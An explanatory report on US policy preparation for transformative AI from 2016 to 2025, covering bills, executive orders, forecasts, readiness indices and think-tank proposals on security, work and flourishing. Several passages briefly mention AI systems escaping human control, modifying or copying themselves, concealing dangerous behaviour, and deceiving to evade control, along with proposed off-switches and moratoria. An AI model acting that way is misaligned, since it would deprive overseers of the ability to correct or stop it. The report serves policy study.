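# How Governments Prepare for Transformative AI: Security, Work and Human Flourishing

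## What governments are preparing for and the tools they have

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence, whatever its design, that would change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments, legislatures and research organisations have tried to prepare for it, most visibly in the United States, on three grounds: national security, work and income, and human flourishing. National security covers shifts in military power, attacks that AI makes easier, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Work and income covers the chance that AI takes over much of the labour that most households depend on for their living. Human flourishing broadly means living well, including having health, purpose, relationships and freedom, though policy documents seldom define it. The ground a lawmaker starts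 from largely determines which agency is given responsibility.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined the term in 2016, and forecasters often turn it into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of that study, which the researchers checked and revised and the research organisation RAND published. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined by its abilities, and usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's charter uses "most economically valuable work" as its test, whereas Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score models on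 ten domains of human cognition, with GPT-5 reaching 57 per cent. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as in the name of its Super Intelligence Force.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or military power. These stages need not arrive together. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads much faster, so the delay may be shorter for AI, but a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could still both be right.

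The wording of a statute determines who must comply and from what date. Senator Mike Rounds's bill *S. 2604* (2025) defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Congress then enacted a version of the bill without that definition as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), which requires a Pentagon committee to plan for AGI. The omission does limited harm because the section binds only defence officials, who can agree on a meaning among themselves.

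A law that penalizes companies needs a firmer definition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) applies to anyone who develops a system using more than 10^26 computing operations in training, and a violation carries a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Developers can work out in advance whether a model will exceed that threshold. But the threshold is crude, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the amount of computing does not determine how capable a model is, and developers can train to just below the limit. The Act addresses some of this by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. The Act also defines superintelligence by three traits (long autonomous operation, human-level performance across most domains, and the potential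 to modify itself in ways that could escape control), but it uses that vaguer term only for what the government must study and attaches no fine to it.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has the heaviest penalties and the loosest wording. Its summary defines superintelligence as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition is close to what Rounds called AGI, and "a broad range" is arguably easier to meet than his "most". Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as Axios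 reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the ban had already been law with that wording, prosecutors could have argued that it covered a product on the market. The wording was not yet final, and Sanders's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the legislation as "forthcoming".

### Pace and forecasts

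METR, a non-profit group that tests frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. On METR's original chart the horizon doubled about every four months. That chart is limited at the upper end because most of its tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Progress stayed exponential on some measures, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue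 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Multiplying task length by ten also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend looks more reliable than any single estimate of the horizon. When the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The most serious doubt is whether the chart reflects performance on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with 4 hours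 on METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether AI is speeding up its own development. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of AI improving AI, in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly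 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and cautions that many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested. In early 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in about 2033, on a definition easier to meet than many. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap comes from how the questions were framed. Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of a single definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. They also report on a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel, which published its first results in November 2025. Its members expected sizeable effects on society by 2040, and the median expert thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". A law begun in late 2026 that took two years to pass and two more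 to implement would take effect in late 2030, too late for Kokotajlo's date but about 17 years before the researchers' 2047.

### The tools of American government

The president can act in days, Congress usually needs months or years, and only Congress can provide money.

| Tool | Who uses it | What it can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President | Directs federal agencies, within powers that the Constitution or existing laws give | The next president can revoke it |
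| National security memorandum | President | Directs defence and intelligence agencies, sometimes in secret | The next president can revoke it |
| Authorising law | Congress and president | Creates offices, duties, penalties and programmes, and often says how much Congress may spend on them | Usually supplies no money itself |
| Appropriation | Congress and president | Releases the money, in most cases for one year | Congress has to renew it |
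| Agency guidance | A department or agency | Explains how officials read a law or what practice they recommend | Does not bind companies as a law would |
| State law | State legislature and governor | Regulates companies that do business in the state | Congress can override it, a step called preemption |

The United States has used several of these tools in turn to control American investment in Chinese technology, as Kraus (2026) recounts in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. President Biden ordered the controls in 2023 under an emergency-powers law. The Treasury then wrote regulations that prohibit some investments and require notice of others, including investments in AI systems above set levels of computing power. In December 2025 Congress gave the Treasury clear authority of its own to revise those rules. It also authorised $150 million a year for two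 years to run the scheme, which the Treasury can spend only once Congress appropriates the money.

Congress made that last change in the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, the yearly defence policy law. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to be seen voting against the armed forces, so the bill includes many measures that would stall on their own. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the version for fiscal year 2026, and Kraus finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the NDAA. The provisions need not be strictly military. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, began as a proposed NDAA amendment. But the bill mostly directs the Defense Department, so it suits proposals about model security better than ones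 about wages or loneliness. Negotiators can also drop a provision at the last moment, as they did with a clause that would have preempted state AI laws shortly before the fiscal 2026 bill passed.

The president can veto any of these bills. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators when everybody votes. It rarely does so, but in January 2021 it completed an override of President Trump's veto of that year's NDAA, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. An AI bill with only a bare majority would not have enough votes to override a veto.

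### What three agencies can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack. The department gave it that name and role in June 2025 and told it to work through voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI can test what companies hand over, report on it and write voluntary standards. It would need a law to give it a general power to stop releases. Private evaluators have a similar weakness. Mother Jones observes that METR sees only what company policy allows.

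The Labor Department has no authority over AI models. Its Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official figures on jobs and pay, and other offices fund training and oversee the unemployment insurance that the states run. The department can therefore detect job displacement and help affected workers through existing programmes, but it would need an act of Congress to create a new benefit or to cover people whom unemployment insurance excludes.

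The Pentagon's strength is its purchasing power. Under the 2026 NDAA, it must write security standards for AI systems, impose them on its contractors, and build a common framework for assessing the models it uses. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the timetable fits the technology, because the framework is due in June 2027 and the first required assessments in January 2028, while developers release new frontier models many times a year. The assessment requirement covers only "major" systems, those with at least 500 users in the department a year, and excludes systems still in research. The department's most powerful model might therefore go unassessed if it had only thirty users. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (the fit between what a system does and what people intend), and Kraus expects that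 the assessments may focus less on safety than the text of the law suggests.

A presidential memorandum can move the same department much faster. In June 2026, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how that update would fit with the slower guidelines Congress had ordered.

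### From framing to proposal

A framing describes a problem in a way that implies who should deal with it and how. It becomes a proposal when someone adds a diagnosis, a responsible agency, an instrument and a measure of success. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's diagnosis is that Congress lacks test data on systems approaching human-level ability. The responsible agency is the Energy Department, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the instrument is compulsory testing, with code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) available to the department on request. The measure of success is evidence good enough to support a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. The senators list damage to labour markets among the harms to look for, but a classified testing programme could do little for people who had lost their jobs.

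People who agree that AGI is a security problem can still propose opposite policies because they fear different threats. Some most fear a Chinese lead and have called for a government effort like the Manhattan Project, while others most fear a rogue system and have called for a moratorium. Jim Mitre, a vice-president of RAND, argues against pursuing either policy alone, because a crash programme might push China into a race and a moratorium might let China or another country pull ahead.

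Suppose tests showed that a new model could do most software engineering without supervision. Present systems fall short of that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

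If governments treat the imagined model as a security problem, their concern is what it could do to other people's software, since a model that can repair a hospital's code can also find ways to break into it. CAISI is the natural agency to handle this. The bill requires developers to submit such models for testing before release, and its sponsors try to attach it to the NDAA. They judge the bill by how many serious flaws defenders fix before attackers can use the model. The rule has to apply as soon as a laboratory has a model with this capability, because a single stolen copy could do the damage.

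If the model is treated as a labour problem, it matters once employers start using it. The Labor Department takes charge, and the bill funds monthly counts of programming jobs, longer unemployment benefits and retraining, so it needs an appropriation as well as an authorising law. Its sponsors check how many displaced programmers have work at similar pay a year later. Sarma and colleagues advise that workforce measures can respond to observed effects on the labour market. This avoids a costly programme if the job losses never come, but help may arrive after families have spent their savings, a harm that the security bill's measures of success would not capture.

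The flourishing version is harder to write. Programmers might keep their income but lose their craft, colleagues and standing, while people who could never afford custom software would now have it. No federal department has human flourishing as its mission. A sponsor might choose the Department of Health and Human Services, which would fund adult education and community groups and survey the same people for years about their health, friendships and sense of purpose. Better answers would count as success. Opponents could reply that the government should not set such a target, and even a supporter would struggle to separate the model's effect on those answers from the effect of everything else in respondents' lives.

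## 2016 to 2024: from adopting AI to planning for general intelligence

In 2016 the White House considered general intelligence too remote to shape policy. By late 2024 a commission advising Congress wanted the government to race to acquire it. Most proposals in between were about adopting AI: more research money, more trained staff and faster use by government and industry.

### The White House reports of 2016

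The Obama administration published two reports on AI in its last four months. The first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out in October from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The report distinguished narrow AI, built for a particular kind of task such as translation, from general AI, its term for AGI. It agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy".

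The council also thought that, whatever the date, the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, because work on existing security, privacy and safety problems would build the capacity to handle worse ones. This is a case for low-regret measures, which cost little or are useful even if the feared development never comes. The argument works well for research and for hiring experts, but less well for powers that a government would need only if the fears came true, such as the power to halt a dangerous training run. The council proposed no such powers.

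As a hedge, the council recommended that officials watch for milestones in AI at home and abroad, and that companies warn the government when one was near. Researchers suggested several signs that general AI might be approaching, including systems that could handle broader and less structured tasks, a single method replacing several, and progress on transfer learning, where skill gained on one task carries over to others. The council's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. By 2023 people were using chatbots for all of these tasks. But the council had attached no policy to any milestone, so officials had to do little more than report when one was reached.

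The second report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), came out on 20 December, a month before President Obama left office. It cited estimates that AI threatened between 9 and 47 per cent of jobs over the next decade or two. The range is wide because researchers counted different things. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who produced the high figure, asked experts which whole occupations machines could take over. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, produced the low figure by looking at the tasks within each job, and found few jobs that machines could do entirely.

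Both studies found that low-paid or less-educated workers were most at risk. On Frey and Osborne's figures, 83 per cent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, against 4 per cent of those paying over $40. The OECD researchers estimated that only 1 per cent of American workers with a bachelor's degree held highly automatable jobs. White House economists therefore studied drivers most closely and estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. They expected work that needed creativity, judgment or social skill to withstand automation. Chatbots that draft reports and write software have since made that expectation much less reliable.

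The Executive Office of the President thought displaced workers mainly lacked skills, so it proposed raising job-training funds sixfold, from $3 billion to $18 billion a year. At $6,000 a person, the increase would retrain another 2.5 million people a year, while the main federal programme was training about 175,000. The Office also wanted wage insurance, which would replace up to half the lost pay of displaced workers who took lower-paid jobs, and longer unemployment benefits in states with heavy job losses. Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans were then receiving unemployment insurance. If job losses approached Frey and Osborne's estimate, the system "may need to be significantly upgraded", but officials did not specify how or at what level of losses. They rejected replacing the safety net with a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, because they thought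 it meant giving up on keeping people employed.

Congress enacted neither the sixfold increase nor general wage insurance. However, GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* reports that President Trump's February 2019 order on AI led to more money for research institutes and, in January 2021, to a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office in the White House.

### The National Security Commission on AI

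Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain*, the Microsoft and Google members abstained on two chapters of the 756-page final report because of perceived conflicts of interest. A wider conflict remained, because companies like theirs stood to gain if the government bought more AI.

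The commissioners had in mind powerful but narrow systems. In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI declared an "age of deployed AI" and listed the technology's limits, including poor performance when conditions differed from those in training. It also called forecasting difficult, because few people five years earlier would have predicted systems that wrote almost like humans. *AI in Context*, a chapter of NSCAI's March 2021 *Final Report*, has a passage on more general AI but describes AI's abilities to date as narrow and deep. The commissioners were alarmed that a rival might put these narrow systems to use first, and the *Final Report* warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

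Its proposals therefore focused on speed and scale. The commission wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, with common digital infrastructure and a workforce that could use it. Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) reports that it wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion. Outside defence, it wanted annual research funding to double each year to reach $32 billion in 2026, which implies $2 billion in 2022. It also called for a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice-president, a digital service academy and a lead over China of at least two generations in advanced chips.

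The executive summary discusses workers mainly as a source of talent and mentions job reskilling once, as part of an education act meant to help America compete. It also treats loss of control narrowly. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted the United States to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

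Congress and the Biden administration acted on much of the chip agenda. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidised domestic manufacturing, and that October the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. President Biden did not create the proposed council, and civilian research funding stayed far below the levels needed to reach $32 billion.

### Executive Order 14110

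OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it gained about 100 million users in two months. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which treated the most capable models as potentially dangerous in their own right. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs, how they protected model weights and what their safety tests found. The initial reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control through deception. Federal reporting rules now covered loss of control, seven years after the White House had set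 superintelligence aside.

The president told the Council of Economic Advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market. He told the Labor Department to examine how well existing programmes could help displaced workers and to write good practices for employers.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to review the actions taken under it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring regular reports from developers but had not finalized it, so the reporting scheme had little basis without the order. Some of the work lasted. The department's AI Safety Institute, set up alongside the order, became CAISI, and Hawley and Blumenthal reused the order's main computing threshold in their bill.

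### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

Legislation would have been harder to undo. In the autumn of 2023, four senators (Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young) held nine forums with more than 150 experts. Their report, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed suggestions for Senate committees, which would still have to write the bills.

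The senators wanted non-defence spending on AI to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, the level NSCAI had proposed, and suggested emergency appropriations to close the gap. The money would go to research, testing, chip design and AI in government. Defence funding would be additional, and the senators set no amount for displaced workers.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group saw the threat to jobs more broadly than the White House had in 2016. It found that workers "from blue collar positions to C-suite executives" were worried, and it asked committees to plan for general-purpose systems that could displace human workers. It suggested the familiar measures of retraining, incentives for employers, and consultation with unions and others. The senators also spoke well of a bill to have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure the effects of automation, including jobs lost and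 created, though the bill would not have provided any help to the people affected.

The senators treated long-term risk similarly. They favoured rules based on what a model can do over rules based on its size, and asked committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before release. They acknowledged that experts disagreed about what AGI was, and asked committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. This request is in the national security chapter, so the defence and intelligence committees would see AGI as their business, but the committee responsible for unemployment insurance might not.

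That Congress ended in January 2025 without appropriating the $32 billion. It also did not enact the jobs-data bill or general rules on AI risk. Rounds then pursued the AGI request through the defence committee he sat on, with the bill that led to the Pentagon's planning committee.

### What readiness indices measure

Researchers were meanwhile comparing how prepared countries were, using readiness indexes that combine many national statistics into one score. An index's compilers choose indicators, put them on a common scale, average them into components and combine the components. The score depends heavily on which indicators they choose.

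The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores economies from 0 to 1 on four equally weighted components: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The June 2024 edition uses data for 2023 and covers 174 economies. Singapore came first with 0.80, followed by Denmark with 0.78, and the United States scored 0.77.

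Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates governments on their readiness to use AI for the public's benefit. Its 2024 index gave 188 countries a score out of 100, based on 40 indicators under three headings (government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure). The United States ranked first with 87 and Singapore second with 84. The 2025 edition covers 195 governments and has six headings: policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

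These are reasonable measures of whether a country can put AI to use, but poor guides to how it would cope with mass unemployment. The IMF does count the share of people covered by social protection, but a benefit that runs out after six months still counts as coverage. Averaging also hides weak points. A country with 0.9 on three IMF components and 0.5 on human capital and labour policy would score 0.8, level with Singapore. Countries with high scores may also be more exposed to disruption. The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, by replacing or assisting workers, against 26 per cent in low-income countries. A country that adopts AI quickly could also face the disruption sooner.

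The gap is wider for loss of control. The IMF's regulatory component covers whether the legal framework can adapt to digital business and whether the government enforces its laws. A country could score well on it without any means of detecting a rogue system or any legal power to shut one down. The United States ranks near the top of both indices, yet CAISI cannot block a release. Oxford Insights' resilience heading is a step towards covering such shocks, though high scores under the other five headings can still outweigh a low score for resilience. A separate index now rates countries on their governance of frontier risks.

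### Two plans for general intelligence

Two American texts published in 2024 treated AGI itself as something to plan for. One was *A Playbook for AI Policy*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. It began with the prediction, shared by the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, that AGI or something like it would arrive before 2030. Those executives had an interest in the claim, but the think tank also pointed to the rapid improvement of language models between 2019 and 2022. It expected advanced systems to be able to replicate the work of accountants and data scientists, whose jobs White House economists had considered fairly safe from automation in 2016.

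The playbook put four aims side by side:

- keeping the American lead, through tighter security at AI companies, easier construction of power plants and data centres, and limits on exports to adversaries
- protecting against AI-powered threats, by testing models for weapons uses, overseeing the training of only the strongest ones and requiring reports of serious malfunctions
- building state capacity, with more money and expert staff for the agencies that would do the testing
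- protecting human integrity and dignity, by monitoring AI's effects on jobs, banning non-consensual deepfake pornography and requiring political advertisers to disclose their use of AI

State capacity is the most useful addition, because a testing rule achieves little if the agency has no one who can run the tests. The dignity measures are less substantial. The Manhattan Institute thought advanced AI could automate much of the economy, but its only proposal for workers was that the government monitor job markets. Deepfakes were easier to address, and in May 2025 Congress and President Trump made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including ones made with AI.

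In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made its first recommendation a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It described AGI as matching or exceeding humans in all cognitive domains and surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence.

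The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. These companies would be reluctant to build for the government if its funding might stop after a year. The commission also asked Congress to direct the defence secretary to give parts of the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that ranks defence orders. A supplier with a DX order for chips or electrical equipment must fill it before lower-rated and commercial orders, so other buyers might have to wait longer.

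The original Manhattan Project was a secret programme under army command, whereas the commission proposed paying private companies to do most of the work. Neither request set conditions for keeping the resulting system under human control or provided for the workers it might replace. Critics soon warned that the plan risked a race with China. A year later, Congress ordered something far smaller, a Pentagon planning committee.

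## January to July 2025: one White House request and the rival answers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's order on AI. The new order's one-sentence policy section commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" as a means of promoting human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order doesn't define flourishing, and later policy proposals gave it several meanings. Economic competitiveness is also a different aim from secure incomes, because companies can beat foreign rivals while employing fewer people.

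The order gave three White House advisers (on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security) 180 days to write an action plan. They had to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy advisers and his budget director, but could decide which departments to involve, so the Labor Department had no guaranteed role.

### The request for information

In February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain. The Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2025) allowed anyone to reply in up to 15 pages by 15 March. OSTP suggested about twenty topics, from chips to export controls. One was "education and workforce", but none concerned household income, health or community life. OSTP said the plan was meant to sustain American dominance and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering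 private companies, so anyone who wanted new duties for developers had to argue against the premise of the request.

The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments soon after the deadline, and the White House later counted more than 10,000. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, said in *Comments Received in Response to* (2025) that officials also planned to use them for a separate research strategy. Early surveys of the replies differ on what respondents wanted. Just Security found agreement on energy and data centres, federal preemption of state laws, export controls, wider use of AI and clearer copyright rules. Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* found that respondents generally wanted risk management and human rights to come first. With thousands of replies, each survey could be right about the ones its writers read. Six replies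 from two AI companies and four policy organisations show the range of argument among specialists, but not public opinion.

### Loss of control and the testing of models

Several respondents expected AGI within a few years. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, cited forecasts that systems able to replace much computer-based work could emerge as early as 2026, and robots able to build a car from written instructions by 2030. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, instead used the term "powerful AI" for a system that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any software a person can, work alone for days or weeks, and operate laboratory and factory equipment. The company thought such a system could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and narrowed this to late 2026 or early 2027 in its public summary.

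The most drastic requests came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Van Beek (2025), who had advised John Thune, the Senate majority leader, for 20 years, wrote its reply, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*. He presented loss of control as a threat to the presidency, because a rogue system, or a rival authority armed with AI, could take power from it. He wanted a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including any able to improve or copy themselves. He also wanted every advanced system to have an off-switch that would halt it automatically when it behaved dangerously, after which only a person could restart it. The most capable systems would need a dead-man's switch, which normally stops a machine unless someone keeps renewing permission for it to run.

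Van Beek asked for regular tests of these switches. He did not explain how to recognise dangerous behaviour that a system was concealing, or what measurement would decide which systems the moratorium covered.

Anthropic argued that the government should first build the capacity to test models for weapons-related abilities, then require developers to run the tests if they produced evidence of critical risks. It cited two results as evidence that testing was urgent. Its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, answered most of Anthropic's questions about making such weapons, even when the questions were plainly malicious. DeepSeek competes with Anthropic, which is a reason for government testers to repeat the second test.

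The Foundation for American Innovation wanted a compulsory measure sooner. Less than two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, it asked him to reinstate the order's requirement that developers report to the government. The requirement would be based on models' measured ability instead of a computing threshold, so only developers whose models significantly advanced the state of the art would have to report. The foundation also proposed a round-the-clock AI operations centre, coordinated from the National Security Council, that could use the Defense Production Act to get current information from companies.

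In *Securing American AI Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, argued that accidents and misuse would damage public trust in AI and so slow its adoption. It therefore proposed that developers confidentially report dangerous new abilities before release, and that the government set up a voluntary hub for AI incidents, like the schemes that aviation and drug regulators run. Companies might well share more with a confidential, voluntary scheme than with a regulator, but the company with the worst incident would have the strongest reason not to report it.

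OpenAI offered cooperation in return for relief from state laws. Its vice-president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), complained of 781 AI-related bills in the states that year and proposed a voluntary partnership run by the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would share information about risks and capabilities, and in return would be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane acknowledged that only Congress could override those rules. The bargain favours the companies, because joining a "purely voluntary" scheme would let them escape binding laws.

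### Chips, power and stolen models

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, argued that a market failure leads AI developers to spend too little on security, because one that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and financing for computing clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, each needing as much energy as several nuclear plants. In return, companies would have to defend their models and computing centres against attacks by foreign states. Security would become a condition of help that every developer wanted, so no company would lose ground by paying for it. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, about 4 per cent of American grid capacity according to a forum summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's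 RFI on AI policy*.

IFP, Anthropic and the Foundation for American Innovation all asked the Commerce Department to control exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for the initial training of a model, but IFP said it was 20 per cent better at running a trained one. Running models had become more important because the newest ones improve their answers by computing for longer. IFP also warned that broad bans could weaken American chipmakers and push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, so it suggested easier export terms for chips with features such as location tracking. Under the rules of the time, smugglers could obtain around 100,000 advanced chips without a licence by setting up about 60 shell companies and having each order 1,700.

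OpenAI extended the security argument to copyright. Lehane wrote that Chinese developers would train on whatever they liked, and that if American companies lost the fair use defence, the race was "effectively over". The journalist Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, noted how well this argument suited the company, which would save money if it did not have to license the material.

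### Work and flourishing

Only some of the replies dealt with job loss at any length. The Foundation for American Innovation expected AI to outperform people in most cognitive domains within a year or two. It compared the possible effect with the "China shock", in which competition from Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million American manufacturing jobs. Many of the workers who lost those jobs were older and had skills specific to one industry, and the new jobs were often in other parts of the country. The foundation thought AI might be easier to adjust to because the losses would be spread across regions and income levels, so replacement jobs might be closer, and because AI tutors could make retraining easier. But retraining only helps if there is work to retrain for, which is doubtful if the foundation's forecast is right.

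Its requests were modest by comparison. It asked the Labor Department to confirm that people in occupations at high risk from AI qualified for existing help for dislocated workers, to pay for trials of AI-assisted retraining, and to improve the data from mass-layoff notices. Van Beek wanted the department to report regularly, state by state, on which jobs AI was replacing. Anthropic wanted the government to understand AI's economic effects better. None of IFP's twelve recommendations were for displaced workers, and the Federation of American Scientists focused on training more teachers.

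Of the six respondents, only Van Beek built a set of requests around flourishing. He wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to investigate models capable of superhuman persuasion, Congress to let it penalise their developers, and the government eventually to ban such models. He also proposed a council of religious communities, led by OSTP and the White House Faith Office, to advise on ethical guidelines for AI. He reasoned that about 75 per cent of Americans identified with a traditional faith, yet religious views were largely absent from AI policy. The council would have cost little, but the ban would have been harder to write, because a model that can persuade people to take part in fraud may also be good at persuading them to quit smoking, and Van Beek did not specify when persuasion became superhuman.

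OpenAI quoted the order's policy sentence at the top of its letter, but wrote "global dominance" instead of "global AI dominance". Lehane's idea of the good life was "freedom of intelligence", meaning access to AGI without interference from autocrats or "layers of laws and bureaucracy", so by that definition regulating OpenAI less would itself promote flourishing.

The table sets some of the main requests against the plan that followed.

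| Reply | Request | Framing | Agency named | Instrument | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Beek | Off-switches in advanced systems | Security | None | Federal regulation | No |
| Van Beek | Ban on superhuman persuasion | Flourishing | FTC | Investigations, penalties, then a ban | No |
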